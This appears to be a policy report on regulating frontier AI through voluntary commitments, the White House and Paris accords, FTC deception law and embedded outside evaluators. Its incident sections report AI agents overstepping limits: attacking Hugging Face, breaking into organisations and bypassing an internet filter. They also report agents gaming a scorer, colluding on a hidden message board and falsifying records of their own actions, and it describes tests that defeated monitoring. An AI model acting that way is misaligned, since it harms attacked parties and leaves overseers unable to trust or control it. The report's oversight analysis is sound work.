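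Ayres and Braithwaite would have regulators begin with persuasion because most executives have mixed motives. The same manager may want to make money, obey the law and do right by the public, and an inspector who treats her as a crook can destroy the last two motives. Punishment is also expensive, and companies that expect it learn to fight in court. But an executive who cares only about profit will exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a regulator can rely more on persuasion if companies know it has strong sanctions available.

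The sanctions also need to vary in strength. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows it won't be punished for a minor breach. The same problem arises in the game, where mutual care is stable only if the loss the law would impose on each laboratory, multiplied by the probability that the law passes, exceeds 2. A drastic law that would impose a loss of 20 but has only a 5% chance of passing gives 1, while a mild law that would impose a loss of 4 and has a 60% chance gives 2.4.

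The theory predicts that a body that renounces the threat of law will succeed with companies that already want to be careful and fail with those that don't. The first prediction deserves to be taken seriously, because Braithwaite saw for-profit nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where inspectors never took legal action. Some managers said they agreed that the change was best for the residents. Others said they complied because it was the law, and a body with purely voluntary standards can't count on that motive.

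Braithwaite later adapted the pyramid for poor countries whose governments struggle to control powerful corporations. In this version, which he calls networked escalation, a weak regulator can recruit other organisations to increase the pressure. An AI safety body could similarly start with private advice, then publish its findings, then take them to the company's insurers and largest customers, all without lobbying. But the strongest steps would be up to others, who might not take them.

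### Heading off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies might restrain themselves before any law exists. Campaigning for a law takes citizens time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by offering just enough protection that citizens no longer think it worth the effort.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 15 to citizens and the burden of a successful campaign would be 10. They would gain 5 overall, so they campaign. If companies volunteer protection worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the burden of campaigning, so citizens don't campaign. The companies have avoided the law by providing less than half of what it would have required. Citizens are still slightly better off, because they gain 6 instead of 5. That isn't guaranteed for people who could never have joined the campaign, such as foreigners.

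This theory predicts that a body that doesn't seek legislation will get restraint from companies only as long as somebody else could plausibly campaign for it. If a campaign cost 20, nobody would start one, and the companies would have no reason to offer anything. The body can still affect that cost without lobbying. If its published test results spared campaigners years of research and cut the cost from 10 to 4, the companies would have to offer protection worth more than 11 to prevent a campaign. The three economists found that US companies reduced their toxic releases as more people joined conservation groups, which fits the idea that organised citizens are a threat.

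Companies may also head off regulation with small concessions. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. A safety body that signed up every frontier developer might therefore weaken the pressure for stricter rules that had led them to join.

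Political scientists call the influence of possible state regulation the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once they had headed off the law, the threat weakened, and the industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. A body without that threat behind it would find it harder to get companies to join, and could then expect good results only if the market rewarded them. Legislators could keep some pressure on companies by setting a date in advance to review the results.

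Even a convincing threat of legislation may not be enough to make self-regulation work. Meyer examined European intermodal transport, which moves goods by a combination of ship, rail and road. Self-regulation failed there even though the European Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible and other conditions were favourable. This outcome is possible in the game because mutual haste remains stable however likely the law is. Companies need some way to switch to care together, and a private body might provide one by setting a common standard and a date to adopt it.

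### What voluntary clubs can offer

Prakash and Potoski's theory is the most hopeful for a body without coercive power. They treat a voluntary programme as a club whose members do more than the law requires in return for a benefit outsiders can't have, chiefly the club's good reputation. If that benefit outweighs the burden of membership, companies will join without being threatened. In the game, this is the case where *m* exceeds 2.

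Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. They find that members on average pollute less and comply better with government regulations, although the value of the standard's reputation varies from place to place. These companies were already subject to environmental law, so the result better supports adding a club to regulation than replacing regulation with one.

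A club also has to decide how much to ask of its members. Nash found that government-run voluntary environmental programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how the programmes were designed. An agency has good reason to be selective about which companies it excuses from burdensome rules. A private AI body would face a similar choice. A demanding certificate might attract one or two laboratories, while an easy one might attract them all but give buyers very little information.

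Braithwaite is more sceptical of rewards. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), he argues that companies respond well to rewards in a competitive market because they can't control the market, so they compete. He argues that a regulator is a single authority, so companies put their effort into trying to manipulate it. He therefore considers punishment more useful than reward in regulation. Prakash and Potoski have a reasonable answer, since the reward in their theory comes mainly from the people a company deals with, and a certifier can't hand it out. But if only one body certifies frontier AI and its largest members pay for it, those members can easily put pressure on it.

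The theories disagree most clearly about what happens to voluntary safety work after a legislature drops a bill that companies had feared. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model implies that the work will shrink unless citizens can still threaten a new campaign. Héritier and Eckert would expect it to depend on market incentives, and Prakash and Potoski would expect it to continue as long as customers still value the certificate. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect companies whose managers believe in the work to continue it and the others to cut back.

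## What AI companies have done with their voluntary promises

The leading AI companies have been making formal safety promises to governments since July 2023, and researchers have checked some of these promises. Rost considers such promises the weakest of the six institutional designs he compares, but includes them because they are what currently governs the most capable systems.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more, among them Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous capabilities to applying AI to problems such as climate change. Companies faced no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no system for checking compliance.

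### The record of the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the promises. The promise to protect models from theft, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

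A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

On average, companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across companies.

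| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help solve society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. The bottom score has two values because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero for protecting model weights in the text but full marks in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their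 models from theft.

Companies were best at keeping promises that suited their commercial interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five published the safety evaluations they had run.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences against spies in detail, so a low score for protecting model weights is weak evidence of poor security. However, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company managed to document each of the three practices.

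The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. And a company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* says of the promises in general that it isn't clear the companies did the work only because of the pledge.

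The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices but has no power to enforce it, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that point added only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap. The gap more likely exists because the members were mostly the largest developers, which had the most staff to write safety documents and faced the most scrutiny.

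The US AI Safety Institute had a clearer effect. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and they earned it through their testing agreements with the institute. The institute couldn't compel them to share anything, but a promise to share information with "governments" didn't mean much until it provided an office to receive the information and staff able to use it.

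After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stand by the promises they had made to Joe Biden. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody formally cancelled the promises after Trump took office, so companies could keep citing them or quietly ignore them.

### From Seoul to Anthropic's revised policy

The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 covered companies from more countries. The 16 signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Their eight commitments aimed to improve risk management, increase accountability and make the companies open enough for outsiders to judge the results.

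The most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep its risks below a threshold, which each company would set for itself. The companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but some missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework that August. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, two of which, Nvidia and Magic, were not original signatories.

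Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises of a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for better safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

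Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), saying that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and that no company could put the strongest safeguards in place without government help.

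Critics thought the company was abandoning its main promise as it became harder to keep. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR had some sympathy for the decision but told TIME he worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company and fits the game in which a careful laboratory earns less than a hasty rival, but it works badly as a general rule. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither will pause. The rule also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how far ahead it is. OpenAI's framework has had a comparable clause since 2025 that allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

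The revision does not fit well with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. The summit created no body that could rule on whether Anthropic had broken its promise, and a company that sets its own thresholds can usually argue that it hasn't. Publishing the policy still had some value, because anyone could compare the old version with the new one, whereas a private assurance to a minister could have been dropped without anyone noticing.

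### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, both companies held back some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

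Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety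 tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its limits in internal tests.

Delays like these are expensive, so they are better evidence of restraint than any signed promise. There is much less evidence that an outside safety body caused them. OpenAI announced its August pause eight days before METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Another incident and the company's own tests reportedly led to the later decisions. METR may have influenced OpenAI privately during the investigation, but neither organisation has shown that it did.

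Other outsiders put more obvious pressure on the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the leading developers by then, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), and a Senate inquiry followed in September. Executives had reason to fear lawsuits, new laws, angry customers and further accidents.

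OpenAI's own framework may have mattered too. It requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. The written rule probably made it easier for staff to argue for stopping. But Anthropic paused some of its work after weakening its promise to do so, and Meta delayed its Muse model while its chief executive was rejecting industry-wide coordination. Incidents can evidently persuade companies to hold back without a promise, so a promise to pause is most useful before an incident, when people can still disagree about the danger.

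### The White House accord

President Trump published the accord of 29 September as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its official title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

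Each company made four commitments:

1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without permission.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
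4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and to make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies promise to take them either way. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

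According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the six companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in some form. The commitment on hacking was more timely, since three of them had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they weren't supposed to.

The 2023 promises had no deadlines. The deadlines announced for the accord on 3 December include hiring an auditor by the end of the year and setting minimum standards a month later. By 31 December, each company is also to form its internal team and announce how it will put the controls in place. Its board committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, but CNA quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" do this.

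Outsiders will be able to check some of these steps, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It will be much harder to establish whether the company's controls are "robust", because the company will write the standards itself, a month after hiring the auditor who is supposed to apply them. None of the four commitments requires it to publish what the auditor finds. Wang and colleagues had recommended that promises be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. The dates make the accord more precise than its predecessor, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, faces the same demands as OpenAI, and the public would still depend on the companies for news of failures.

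The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility, including the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. But it says a new developer that never signed would face no obvious consequence for ignoring the accord, and smaller companies had no say in terms that courts might later treat as normal good practice. The signatories don't know whether a clean audit would protect them or what the government might do after a bad one. Cato fears that officials could use export controls, as they did with Anthropic's models. An accord without stated sanctions can therefore be too weak to restrain a reckless company while still leaving an administration free to punish one it dislikes.

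### The Paris call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) adds four civil-society and research groups, including LawZero and SaferAI, and reports that others can still join.

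The United States and China did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic are on the Paris list.

The call's signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI accountable, and to share information and early warnings. The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. But the call sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could both honour it while one released a model the other would have withheld. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call had no means of enforcement.

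The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is more supportive of legislation than the White House accord, and records a consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". OpenAI and Anthropic have thus told one group of governments that rules are needed and promised another that they will police themselves. A company can support regulation and also police itself, but the governments that could do most to regulate the American companies didn't sign the Paris text.

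### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce some of these promises without a new law. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. The Cato Institute notes that by making their commitments public, the signatories of the White House accord may have given the FTC grounds to punish any breach.

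Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC would have to show that the company made a claim or left something out in a way that was likely to mislead consumers, that consumers who took the company at its word were acting reasonably, and that the claim or omission was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices, such as whether to buy the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material, which would help it in a case about a frontier model.

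If an AI company says on its website that an independent auditor checks its controls, but it has never hired one, the case against it would be fairly easy. The case would be much harder if the company said its controls were "robust" and a model then escaped from a test, because the company could argue that robust controls sometimes fail. A promise about the future is also difficult, since breaking it doesn't prove that the company was insincere when it made it.

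The FTC would also have to show that the company made the claim. The White House announced the December deadlines, so a company might say it never made those promises to its customers. The accord would help the FTC because it says the four layers of control will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The plans the companies are due to announce by 31 December would help more because they will be the companies' own statements.

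The FTC has punished companies outside frontier AI for breaking promises. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. The charges included misrepresenting its compliance with an advertising industry code, and the FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a similar order. A first offence usually brings an order rather than a fine, but the order can make a voluntary promise binding for 20 years and require regular outside assessments.

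The FTC has used deception law against companies that build AI. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, which ran a photo app, of misleading users about facial recognition and deleting their pictures, and made it destroy the models it had trained on those pictures. It later took action against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could do a lawyer's work. But the FTC does not appear to have brought a deception case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety commitment. Its investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026, might lead to the first such case.

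Deception law discourages precise promises, because they are easier to sue over. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise "appropriate safeguards" instead of a 30-day test. The law also does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise. Anthropic announced its February revision, so customers who read the new policy could hardly claim that it still guaranteed a pause. The law also protects only people who rely on a company's claims, and many victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus would never have seen those claims.

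Enforcement also depends on politics. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in the Slaughter case, the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, and the current president has praised the companies' "self-policing". In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's policy on AI. But state attorneys general don't answer to the president, and they can enforce their own states' laws against deceptive business practices. If one of the six companies falsely claimed to have an auditor, a state could sue even if the FTC chose not to.

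## What outside evaluators without legal powers have changed

Outside evaluators have found flaws that AI companies then fixed, and have pushed companies to explain more about accidents and risks. There seems to be no public case of an evaluator stopping a release, although OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped some of its deployment decisions.

### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest changes are security fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes CAISI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that had looked harmless because of OpenAI's other defences, then showed that an attacker could get past those defences. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

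OpenAI would surely have fixed flaws like these once it learned of them. But it hadn't recognised the danger, so the outside testers probably got them fixed sooner, perhaps before a criminal found them.

The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the institute tested them weekly on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with tools that OpenAI doesn't give the public. OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering fixes, stricter enforcement of its policies and extra training for the filters that catch dangerous requests. Weekly testing suits this work because testers can attack a safeguard again soon after the company repairs it.

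The institute also tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, where it found the universal jailbreak that Gadinis recounts. The finding shows that the safeguards had a general weakness shortly before launch. It counts as influence only if OpenAI then changed the safeguards. An outside evaluator would also need to test the new version, because a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

METR has tested a different kind of safeguard, the systems that watch for misbehaviour by a company's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. Anthropic got a 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version. In October, METR announced in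 its *Updates* that a similar three-week test at OpenAI had also found new vulnerabilities. The practice had spread to a rival company, though by then the July attack had given OpenAI a strong reason of its own to test its monitoring.

These repairs were a small burden compared with delaying a release, and they protected the companies as well as the public. They show that an evaluator without legal powers can help a company that wants help. A finding that a company should stop, or that its safety case is wrong, is a harder test of the evaluator's influence.

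### Criticism of the companies' reasoning

METR has sometimes advised companies on the tests themselves. OpenAI consulted it on experiments to find out how dangerous gpt-oss might become if someone deliberately retrained it. Anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, so OpenAI couldn't recall it after release. In October 2025 METR published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was more confrontational. METR (2026) reviewed the section on the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic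 had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That October, after the review came out, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

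This is good evidence that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can sometimes embarrass it. But METR had found only that the argument was inadequate, not that a model was too dangerous to use, and Anthropic didn't have to withdraw anything. A company might be less receptive to an evaluator who told it to give up a year's revenue.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. The agreement covered seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

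*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that was planned for two days on site but took six, over three visits, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and by the third visit they had about 1,300.

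They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small trials in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, which matters to a company that relies on such records to investigate accidents.

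OpenAI clearly changed what it disclosed. It handed over far more evidence than it had planned to, and Wijk and colleagues say their work partly informed OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI would have had to publish something. But if outsiders hadn't asked for more transcripts, the public account might have been much less detailed.

The investigation could reveal little about remedies because the agreement left them out. The agreement also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, similar behaviour during training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. A regulator with legal powers would probably have started with the safeguards. Shortly before the visit, METR had set out what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder, an AI news site, summarised this as running the models involved, reading full transcripts, interviewing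 staff and searching the training data. The investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

They also had too many transcripts to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They found that it made mistakes and adopted the attackers' point of view too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. More time would have helped, as would a capable model from another company.

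### The terms of access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators negotiated the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything else that mattered to their conclusions, and they said it had not. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts.

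More unusually, they admitted that a worry had affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They feared that if the report was too harsh, other companies might not let investigators in after a serious accident. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission supports the fear that testers will soften their findings to keep their access, and it comes from people who took no fee and had good reason to look tough.

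*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses, but in frontier AI, the details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and evidence about whether the model is safe.

Companies have a legitimate concern that outside evaluators could leak sensitive information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key to public models, though it believes no sensitive information leaked. Evaluators who move between rivals could also carry secrets with them. One proposal would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the more useful things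 an outsider can do.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies train and release models all year, so an agent could start misbehaving after the period the report covers.

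METR accepts access and computing credits for its assessments, but no payment, according to its *Featured Research*. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its finances therefore don't depend on any one company's goodwill, but it still needs companies to give it access to unreleased models.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR described its three-week test at Anthropic as a way to develop good practice for embedded evaluators. In September, Dario Amodei pledged "employee-like access" for outside teams that would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

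Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty may do honest work, but a critical report could put the companies' wider business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

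Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), looks much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the removed material.

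These terms improved quickly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The evaluators could hold the companies to a public promise, and press coverage of the dispute began just before Anthropic announced its terms. This is about the best evidence in the record that publicity can change a company's position, although the talks were apparently moving by 8 October, before Reuters published.

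Anthropic starts new evaluators on tighter terms than METR's. They begin on the lowest of three tiers, where they investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it needs time to build a working relationship, but it also decides when an evaluator moves up, so a new evaluator has a reason to be agreeable at first.

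### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The table sets its four pilots beside METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some internal material off limits; narrow redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
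| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors will see material outsiders rarely see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating, with a possible longer follow-up in early 2027. These projects are worthwhile but aren't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces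 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The mine inspectors Braithwaite studied learned most from people who took them aside, and this rule makes such conversations difficult. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

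In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings gave employees another reason to be careful, and some might now keep warnings to themselves.

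The pilots also leave out the main job in Amodei's original pledge. TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could study one training run well while the company broke a promise about another.

Apollo Research got a valuable right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from staff and can't establish independently, Apollo can't publish it but can report the refusal. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, even though Apollo has no legal power, because readers then know that something is missing. They can't tell whether it is trivial or alarming.

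OpenAI connected the pilots to the White House accord's requirement for outside auditors. The same week, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. The lawsuit can't explain why the programme exists, because Altman had made his pledge two months earlier. But the incidents, Anthropic's example and the accord all gave OpenAI reasons to admit outside evaluators, apart from the evaluators' own arguments.

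### Who selects the evaluators?

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, responded to Amodei's September proposals by asking how companies would select embedded evaluators. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators themselves.

AI companies have mostly chosen good evaluators so far. METR and Apollo have published findings that the companies must have disliked, and even TheZvi, who thinks OpenAI has fallen short of its pledge, calls all four of its assessors good picks. But a company that dislikes a report can let the pilot expire and choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and the public would see only that it still had an embedded evaluator. A legal duty to undergo audits, such as the one in Illinois, doesn't remove this problem if the company still picks the auditor.

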